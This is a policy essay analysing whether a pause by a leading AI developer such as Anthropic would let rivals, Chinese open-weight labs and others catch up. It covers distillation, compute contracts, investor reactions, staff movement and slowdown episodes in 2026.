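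Growing stocks of chips help followers too, including a company that has just paused. Suppose that research speed rises in proportion to computing power, that computing power doubles every year, and that a paused company's chips keep arriving on schedule. A year after it stopped, the company would be able to do research twice as fast, so the work it missed during a three-month pause would take about a month and a half. Its rivals would also be twice as fast, but the gap between them, measured in months, would have halved.

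The record up to late 2026 fits rivals catching up better than leads compounding. Four OpenAI models took first place on Epoch's index between December 2025 and April 2026. Other companies matched them after 126, 112, 96 and 47 days, even though AI was doing more of the research each month. The last two intervals both ended with the release of Claude Fable 5, so they are hardly independent, but they show no sign of a leader pulling away. Google and Meta both made up ground after long stretches behind, which should have been very difficult if leads had been compounding strongly.

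Most of that record comes from a period when people still chose the problems and ran the projects, so it can't rule out compounding at a later stage. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google said it was getting close to recursive self-improvement while its largest models were falling further behind. If a company in third place can reach recursive self-improvement within months of the leader, a leader that paused briefly would lose its place, but no one would gain a runaway advantage. Pausing would be much more dangerous if rivals stopped selling their best models and used them only for their own research, because the company would then resume work without the access to rivals' models that had let Google and Meta recover.

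## How fast do capabilities reach open-weight and Chinese developers?

Developers that publish their models' weights trail the three American leaders, and the strongest of them are Chinese. They could overtake the leaders if a pause lasted long enough. Their releases also determine when a capability permanently leaves its makers' control.

Open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months in early 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. This is weak evidence that the lag is growing, since the choice of rule for what counts as catching up affects the estimate more. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI found that every model that led the index in that time was American.

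The gap in scores between American and Chinese models has varied widely. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, gives approximate readings of Epoch's chart. The United States led by about 26 points in September 2023 and by only about three in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. By November 2025 the gap had widened to about nine.

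Lags on dangerous skills can differ from the general lag. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for hacking ability, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shrunk. But the open-weight models had only matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. The institute said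 it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Moonshot claimed performance comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable.

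Moonshot supported the claim with 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 therefore lost to Fable on most of the tests, even though Moonshot chose them. The selection was also weighted toward vision and agent tasks, which made up 24 of the 35. None tested cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and there was little serious mathematics. On Epoch's own hard mathematics test, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

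The measured lag depended heavily on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, which emphasizes coding and agent tasks, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On an early estimate of K3's ECI, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. A follower can look good on popular tests because it knows what they measure and can train for them, and because it chooses which results to publish. It also looks closer to its rivals because it is compared only with what they have released.

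K3 did have real strengths, though, including matching Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. This matters for the risk of recursive self-improvement because faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability and reported the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

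| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

The gap is much wider than on Moonshot's own benchmarks, which left out this skill. The agencies did not convert the gap into months, but McGuire interpreted it as roughly six. The agencies ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall cyber score for K3 came from a single benchmark. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared K3 with versions that the public cannot use, which is the right comparison for judging who reaches a dangerous capability first.

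K3's potential for criminal use looks more worrying than its rank implies. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed the whole simulated break-in in one run out of ten. The simulation had no active defenders, but the agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once given initial access.

In autumn 2026, published estimates differed on whether the Chinese lag was shrinking or growing. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on 9 October that the performance gap had shrunk to a record low of about 3%. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* on 27 November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

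A percentage difference is a poor guide to how many months a developer is behind. SCSP gives Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 163 and Kimi K3 158, which is also a difference of 3%, but at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, five points take more than four months. The nine-month figure is easier to interpret, but part of it arises because a follower's lag grows every day until its next release. The frontier passed K3's level in early March, with GPT-5.4 Pro. If no stronger Chinese model had appeared by late November, the lag would have been almost nine months by then, even if Chinese developers were working as fast as before. Their next release will be better evidence of whether they have slowed.

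### How capabilities travel

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide what Chinese models can do into two parts. One part is homegrown and comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models as research assistants. How much a pause would slow a follower depends on which of these it relies on.

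The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that something works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the method, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later. Followers also seem to need far less computing power. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, according to Epoch AI, and came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch speculatively estimates that OpenAI used 11 times as much for GPT-5. Some of that difference reflects better methods that were available to everyone by then, but a follower also avoids repeating the leader's failed experiments. A pause would stop the supply of new results from the leader, but rivals could still use what it had already published or demonstrated.

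Followers can avoid the cost of pre-training by downloading another developer's model weights, but the leading American developers publish the weights of only their weaker models. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, and kept those weights secret. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers have built products on them. A pause at Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models secret, would barely affect which models followers can download.

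Staff who change jobs take methods, judgement and sometimes documents with them. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A departing employee's knowledge goes out of date as the old employer makes progress, so it stays current for longer if that employer pauses.

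Theft of a model's weights could eliminate a lead overnight, because the thief gets the finished model without having to train it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead can't be relied on while this remains possible, and that frontier developers are not on track to secure themselves against a state. Parrack counts this as a reason to slow down, since it would give developers time to improve their security. That benefit depends on developers using the time that way, because a company that paused research without improving its security would have to protect the same model for longer with the same defenses.

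### Distillation

Distillation is the channel that people argue about most. A developer collects questions, sends them to a stronger model, discards the poor answers and trains its own model to produce the good ones. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and building 10,750 bilingual training examples, which they used to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story that draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, includes this case. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query.

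American companies allege copying on a far larger scale. SCSP collects Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude, which it attributes to four Chinese firms:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and they cover different periods. If we guess that each of Moonshot's exchanges held 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 34 billion tokens. Developers pre-train large models on trillions. This suggests that distillation from Claude could teach a model how to reason, write code or use tools, but could not replace most of its training.

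In a joint advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running distillation campaigns. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described fake accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts that got models to reveal their reasoning. Their central charge, quoted by CyberScoop, was that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They thought the Chinese state was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

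A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on the country's AI development. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. They are right that the technique is standard, since American developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but that does not address the complaint about fake accounts and breaking terms of service that restrict the use of a model's answers to build a competitor.

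Apart from whether distillation is fair, sources disagree about how much of the catch-up it explains. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the American account supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese account credits domestic engineers.

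The timing does little to show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The agencies say DeepSeek's campaigns began in late 2024 and Moonshot's in mid-2025. If distillation were decisive, the gap on Epoch's index should have been shrinking between January and November 2025, but it tripled. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. The results may differ because distillation helps most with the coding and agent tasks that dominate Artificial Analysis's index. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that "convergence does not establish causation" and that Chinese engineers have made genuine gains.

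K3's uneven results also hint at distillation, which The Decoder suggested may explain why the model was so weak at writing exploits. This is plausible because American developers block many hacking requests, so anyone copying their models would collect few good examples. A model trained independently would be less likely to be weak where American models refuse to answer. But Moonshot may have put little effort into K3's hacking ability.

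Restricting access would be a better test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. If they depend on it heavily, their progress should slow as American companies close fake accounts. This crackdown was under way in late 2026, but the United States was also tightening its limits on chips, which will make it hard to tell the effects apart.

### Would followers slow down too?

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that, for anyone considering a slowdown, what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed. Today's lag comes from a period in which followers always had a moving leader to learn from. If that leader stopped, they would have less and less to copy as they approached its level, and nothing to copy beyond it.

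Several people who disagree about much else accept that followers depend on leaders in this way. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. According to NDTV, Dario Amodei wrote in July that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would normally allow, but does not give it capabilities equal or superior to America's. If he is right, the more Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation, the weaker the case that they would soon overtake American developers who all slowed down together.

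A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let *G* be the gap in points when the leader stops, *v* the follower's usual speed, and *s* the share of that speed that comes from learning from the leader. Suppose that this share shrinks in proportion to the gap that remains. When the remaining gap is *g*, it closes at the rate

v(1 − s) + v × s × (g ÷ G)

Adding up the time needed to close the whole gap gives

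time to catch up = (G ÷ v) × (−ln(1 − s) ÷ s)

The first factor is the usual estimate, about seven months for an eight-point gap at 14 points a year. The second corrects for the follower's dependence on the leader. The table shows how many months the follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

| Share of progress learned from the leader | One leader stops, an equal rival carries on | All leaders stop but keep selling their models | All leaders stop and nothing more reaches followers |
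|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 75% | 7 | 13 | 28 |
| 90% | 7 | 18 | 70 |

If half of a follower's progress came from the leaders and all the leaders stopped, the follower would need about ten months to catch up instead of seven. That leaves a useful margin for a six-month pause but doesn't guarantee that the lead would survive a year-long one. Followers would have to depend very heavily on the leaders to be held back for much longer, unless the leaders also cut off access. Nobody has measured how much of followers' progress comes from the leaders. Even if distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, it may account for much less than half of all Chinese progress, because most of that progress only keeps pace with the frontier and doesn't narrow the gap.

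The main objection, in the column for a single leader that stops, is that followers can learn from whichever company leads next. Several already draw on more than one. The US agencies accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, and Moonshot and Alibaba of using both Claude and GPT. They also described operators who switched automatically to another route when a company blocked one. Followers can also move to a better model very quickly. SCSP notes that MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of Anthropic releasing it.

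If Anthropic had paused alone in October 2026, when OpenAI was level with it on Epoch's index, Chinese developers would have lost almost nothing. They could have kept learning from OpenAI's new models and passed Anthropic's old ones on the usual schedule. If the next company had instead been two months behind Anthropic, followers would have had nothing new to learn from for about two months. The argument that slowing a leader also slows its followers is therefore weak if one company pauses alone and much stronger if every leader pauses.

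The effect of a slowdown also depends on what the leader stops. If it keeps training but delays its releases, followers lose access to its newest work while its lead grows. scaling01 suspected that something like this was happening in July, with OpenAI and Anthropic holding back stronger models while K3 appeared to catch up. If the leader stops training but keeps selling its best model, followers can keep learning from that model until they catch up.

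Capabilities would also spread more slowly if the next leader guarded its models more closely than Anthropic does, and faster if it published them. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, when the model was within a point of the lead. If a company with that policy took first place, open-weight models would no longer lag the frontier.

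## Where would the computing power, money and staff go?

If a pause handed rivals the leader's chips, investors or researchers, they would catch up sooner than the estimates so far suggest. A rival that is *L* months behind and whose research speeds up by a fraction *g* reaches the level at which the leader stopped in

L ÷ (1 + g) months

Suppose five developers have equal computing power, and the leader gives up all its chips to the other four, which split them evenly. If research speed rises in proportion to chips, each rival becomes 25% faster, and a rival six months behind reaches the point where the leader stopped in 4.8 months. If one rival gets all the leader's chips, it needs three months. Both calculations probably overstate how much Anthropic's chips would help rivals, because research also depends on people and ideas, and because FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of the five American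 developers for computing power.

### Who owns Anthropic's chips

Anthropic rents its computing power, mostly from companies that compete with it, invest in it or both. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave a breakdown by supplier, based on a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The SpaceX figure below comes from the version Anthropic published in October.

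| Supplier | Anthropic's planned spending | Relation to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | over $160 billion | Supplies Google-designed chips and guarantees some of the loans that pay for them |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Owns xAI, a rival |
| Google | $111 billion | Rival and investor |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Investor with its own AI products |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | Smaller cloud companies |
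| Microsoft | $31 billion | Investor with its own AI products |

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has begun to lease dedicated data centres, partly to depend less on those companies.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the ownership of one large batch of those leased chips, which are TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company that exists only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale. Other companies own the buildings, and a firm called Fluidstack rents them on Anthropic's behalf. At one of the five sites, Google can take over Fluidstack's lease if Fluidstack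 defaults.

After a default, much of this capacity would probably go to Google, which already runs its own models on TPUs, or to OpenAI, which Broadcom and its lenders also plan to supply. A company used to Nvidia's chips would find TPUs harder to use. Anthropic told investors that it had spent years building the software that spreads its work across different kinds of chip.

Anthropic's long computing contracts would make a pause expensive, but they would also keep rivals from getting most of the chips for as long as Anthropic kept paying. It owes much of the money whether or not it uses the chips, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It could afford to keep paying for some time. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that about $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due in the 12 months after September 2026.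 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its funds at $131 billion before it sold shares to the public. Half a year of payments would take little more than a quarter of those funds.

Computing capacity that hasn't been built yet is less certain. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in total commitments, $213.8 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or comes with a right to cancel. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that $213.8 billion after September 2027. If a pause made lenders doubt that Anthropic would keep paying, some of the planned data centres might go to another customer or never open.

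### The chips that xAI's owner rents to Anthropic

Computing power from xAI has gone to Anthropic, as reported. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, disclosed the deal in its prospectus. The original price was $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage reproduced by Willison (2026). Anthropic needed the chips because it had planned for demand to grow tenfold but was seeing growth at a rate of 80-fold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and later agreed to use part of Colossus II.

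The arrangement has since grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing, including $5.0 billion on short-term contracts. It did not name the supplier, but Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion that quarter. Roughly half of Anthropic's computing spending may therefore have gone to the owner of a competitor. The supplier's share of Anthropic's computing capacity was smaller, because chips on short-term contracts cost more.

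In this case computing power moved toward Anthropic, the developer its own argument treats as careful, because it had more paying customers than it could serve. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that the business professor Ethan Mollick called the deal a blow to the idea that xAI's Grok would stay at the frontier. That may be too strong, because SpaceX kept training Grok 5 at Colossus II and had started by renting out the chips it needed least. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that Colossus 1, which Anthropic uses to run finished models, was a poor place to train Grok because it mixes different types of chip.

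SpaceX can take back the chips it provides to Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so Anthropic could lose the chips by early April and the end of May. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. It had a reason to make this sound easy, since it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic, but the claim is believable because chips are so scarce. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

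This is the part of Anthropic's computing power that could move fastest, and xAI is an obvious recipient. But SpaceX can reclaim it whether or not Anthropic pauses, so a pause would speed up xAI only if it led Anthropic to cancel the contracts or SpaceX to take the chips back. Anthropic might cancel to save money, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop these expensive contracts first. SpaceX might see an opening for Grok and decide that the chips were worth more to it than $3.1 billion a month.

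### What a paused company does with its chips

A company that stops training new models still has to decide what to do with its chips. If it leaves them idle, it is paying for capacity it doesn't use, so it has a strong reason to give back as much as its contracts allow. Rivals gain the most if it does.

The company could use the chips for safety research instead. Rivals would then get none of them, and the research might make the company's next model safer. But it would bring in no income, and outsiders would struggle to verify that the chips were being used for safety research, because safety researchers also train models and some of their methods make models more capable.

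Serving more customers would pay for itself, at least at first. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Forlini's total of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, because together they would mean that Anthropic spent more in the first quarter, when it had less than half the revenue. The $9.7 billion may cover both uses. Even if it does, research took about three-quarters of the computing budget, and moving a quarter of the research chips to serving customers would have increased the capacity for that work by at least three-quarters.

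In the spring Anthropic had to limit how much its customers used Claude, so it could probably have sold any computing power freed by a pause in training. That might have raised its income and taken customers away from rivals. The advantage would fade as rivals released better models. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with others.

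Customers could also leave. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cancel with little or no notice. Some did so when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June 2026. At the end of that month, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales, less than two months' revenue at the third quarter's rate.

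### Would investors fund a rival?

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest on record, raising about $81 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had described a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Under that plan, Anthropic would sell 97% of the shares and existing holders the rest, so nearly all the money probably went to the company.

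Shareholders who dislike a pause can sell their shares, but they can't get their cash back from Anthropic. They also can't easily vote to end the pause, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. A pause would hurt Anthropic mainly when it next needed money, because new shares would raise less at a lower share price and worried lenders would charge more. Lenders already wanted 8.5% on the part of the TPU loan that Broadcom did not guarantee, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, although the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first.

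The offering's success is weak evidence that investors would tolerate restraint. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must weigh its mission against profit. Demand was strong anyway. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, these investors were buying shares in a company that would not slow down alone and whose core business plan was recursive self-improvement.

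OpenAI would certainly try to attract investors' money, because it needs outside funding. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It has also used a rival's restraint to pitch investors before. In April, days after Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners for safety reasons, OpenAI sent investors a memo arguing that it had a critical lead over Anthropic in computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* describes the memo as a likely response to Mythos. Some observers doubted that Anthropic had enough chips to offer the model widely anyway.

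Investors might instead conclude that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought, or that regulation was coming, and mark down every AI company. If a pause moved $100 billion of expected value from Anthropic to rivals worth $4 trillion together, a 2.5% fall across those rivals would cancel their gain. AI companies' finances are also closely linked. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic that would lose value, and Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. The lenders financing Anthropic's TPUs hope to finance OpenAI's chips in the same way, so OpenAI might have to pay more to borrow if Anthropic missed its payments.

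Nobody knows yet which reaction would be larger. By early December, Anthropic's shares had traded for only two weeks, falling below the offer price and then rising about 45% above it, so even a sizeable reaction to news would have been hard to pick out. A better test would be how SpaceX's shares moved on the day a pause became public, since neither company's filings have shown that SpaceX owns any part of Anthropic.

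Extra money may help rivals less than it seems. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. If that is right, a rival with new funds would mostly bid up the price of scarce chips and wait for new data centres. Musk disagreed in October, writing that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. SpaceX competes with many of those companies, so he may not be impartial. But if he is right, investors who moved their money from Anthropic to a rival short of cash could help it substantially.

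### Where researchers have been moving

Up to late 2026, more researchers joined Anthropic than left it. Two datasets cover most of the period. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many recent hires stayed. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures from the company Zeki Data on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

| Company | Hires of the past two years who stayed (2025) | Research staff who joined for each one who left | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 |
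|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

A fast-growing company will have many arrivals for each departure even if people leave at an ordinary rate. If staff grow by a fraction *G* in a year and *r* people join for each one who leaves, then

departures as a share of starting staff = G ÷ (r − 1)

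That gives about 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. The calculation is rough because it combines growth since 2022 with departures in 2025, but this doesn't eliminate Anthropic's advantage. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse, according to Fortune (2025).

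The largest hiring campaign of the period had little visible effect on Anthropic's staffing. In summer 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. OODA Loop reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally good colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that he said employees were staying anyway. Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

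All these figures come from years in which Anthropic was growing and its shares were gaining value. Google DeepMind is a better guide to what happens when a leading developer loses ground. In 2023 it hired about 12 researchers for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only two. Current and former staff told Nolan about frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, high-paying offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, some to found companies.

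Senior staff can leave in quick succession. California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, refuses to enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other, and two of Jumper's colleagues soon followed him. Google's models still recovered that autumn, so a company can lose well-known researchers and remain competitive.

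### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together

Staff nearly moved much faster in November 2023. On the 17th, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, offered Altman a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

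Nobody moved, but the threat was credible because one company could offer the staff jobs and the chips to continue their work. The episode shows how little time a board might have if it imposed a decision that the staff opposed. However, the employees were following a leader rather than responding to a pause, and many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

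At Anthropic the founders would probably announce a pause themselves, so staff who objected would have no obvious leader to follow. The 2023 case would be a closer parallel if directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust forced a pause on unwilling founders. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so they could resist without leaving.

### Would safety-minded staff join a less careful company?

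Many people joined Anthropic because of its mission, and a pause for safety's sake would give them a reason to stay. Researchers care about access to computing power as well as pay, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). If Anthropic stopped training larger models, its safety researchers would have far more chips to work with.

Staff who mainly want to build the most capable model would want to leave a paused company, and they are also the people who could help a rival most. Lilian Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines in July 2026, reportedly to work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, which a paused company could not offer. Nolan notes that relatively few people have the experience to train a frontier model. Even if Anthropic kept 95% of its staff, a competitor could gain much of its knowledge by hiring the other 5%, if they included people with that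 experience.

The mission may also matter less to staff as the company grows. At a growth rate of 152% a year, about 60% of the research staff at any time have been there for less than a year. Axios reported that Amodei had expressed concern about recruits who came for the money. Even committed staff might leave if they thought the pause was pointless, and some might join the new leading developer to try to make it more careful. Nobody has published a survey of what Anthropic's staff would do, and their loyalty while the company was succeeding is weak evidence of how they would respond to a pause.

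| Resource | How fast it could move | Likely recipient | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending | Days to weeks | OpenAI and Google | Strong that customers can leave; how many would is less clear |
| Chips on short contracts | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 | xAI or the highest bidder | Strong on the terms, weak on whether either side would cancel |
| Chips on long contracts | Years, unless Anthropic defaults or gives them up | Google, or OpenAI through Broadcom | Strong |
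| Money already raised | Stays put | Anthropic | Strong |
| New investment | Months to raise, longer to turn into chips | OpenAI, or nobody if the whole sector falls | Weak |
| Individual researchers | Weeks | OpenAI, Google, Meta and start-ups | Good for ordinary moves, none from a pause |
| Most of the staff at once | Days | A company with spare chips and a leader they trust | One threat, in 2023, that nobody carried out |

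## What happened when leading developers were actually slowed?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down several times, usually by choice and once because the US government forced it. In November they still had the two strongest released models, and Anthropic ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index. These episodes come close to natural experiments, in which an event changes one thing and researchers observe what follows, but what stopped varied widely between cases.

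| Episode in 2026 | What stopped | How long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | US government use of Claude | From February | Research and all other sales |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | About two months from April | Use by Anthropic's staff and selected partners |
| Forced withdrawal | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | Sales of older Claude models |
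| OpenAI's first pause | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August | Other training, and sales |
| Anthropic's first pause | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 1 September | Other training, and sales |
| OpenAI's delay | Training of its most powerful models | From September | Sales and new releases |
| Anthropic's delay | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Other research, and sales of current models |

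### Lost sales and withheld models

In July 2025 Claude became the first frontier model allowed to run on the US government's classified networks, according to Fudan University. Anthropic ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful purpose". In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The label required the military to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it for government contracts. Anthropic challenged it in court.

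This was the year's only case of a customer dropping Anthropic for being too strict. Any rival willing to sign the Pentagon's terms stood to gain, which fits Anthropic's argument. But the lost sales must have been small compared with the rest of Anthropic's business. In May investors valued the company at $965 billion, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the ban. Anthropic lost no chips or training time in the dispute, so the case is much better evidence about who supplies the military than about who first reaches a dangerous capability.

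In April Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release broadly and gave it only to selected partners. Amodei wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". About two months after the limited release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had more safeguards, to the public.

In those two months, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and stayed at the top of Epoch's index until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic appeared to be behind all spring in the public rankings, but Fable 5 went straight to first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic lost its public rank for a while by withholding the release, but its researchers kept working throughout, and there is no sign that it lost any technical lead.

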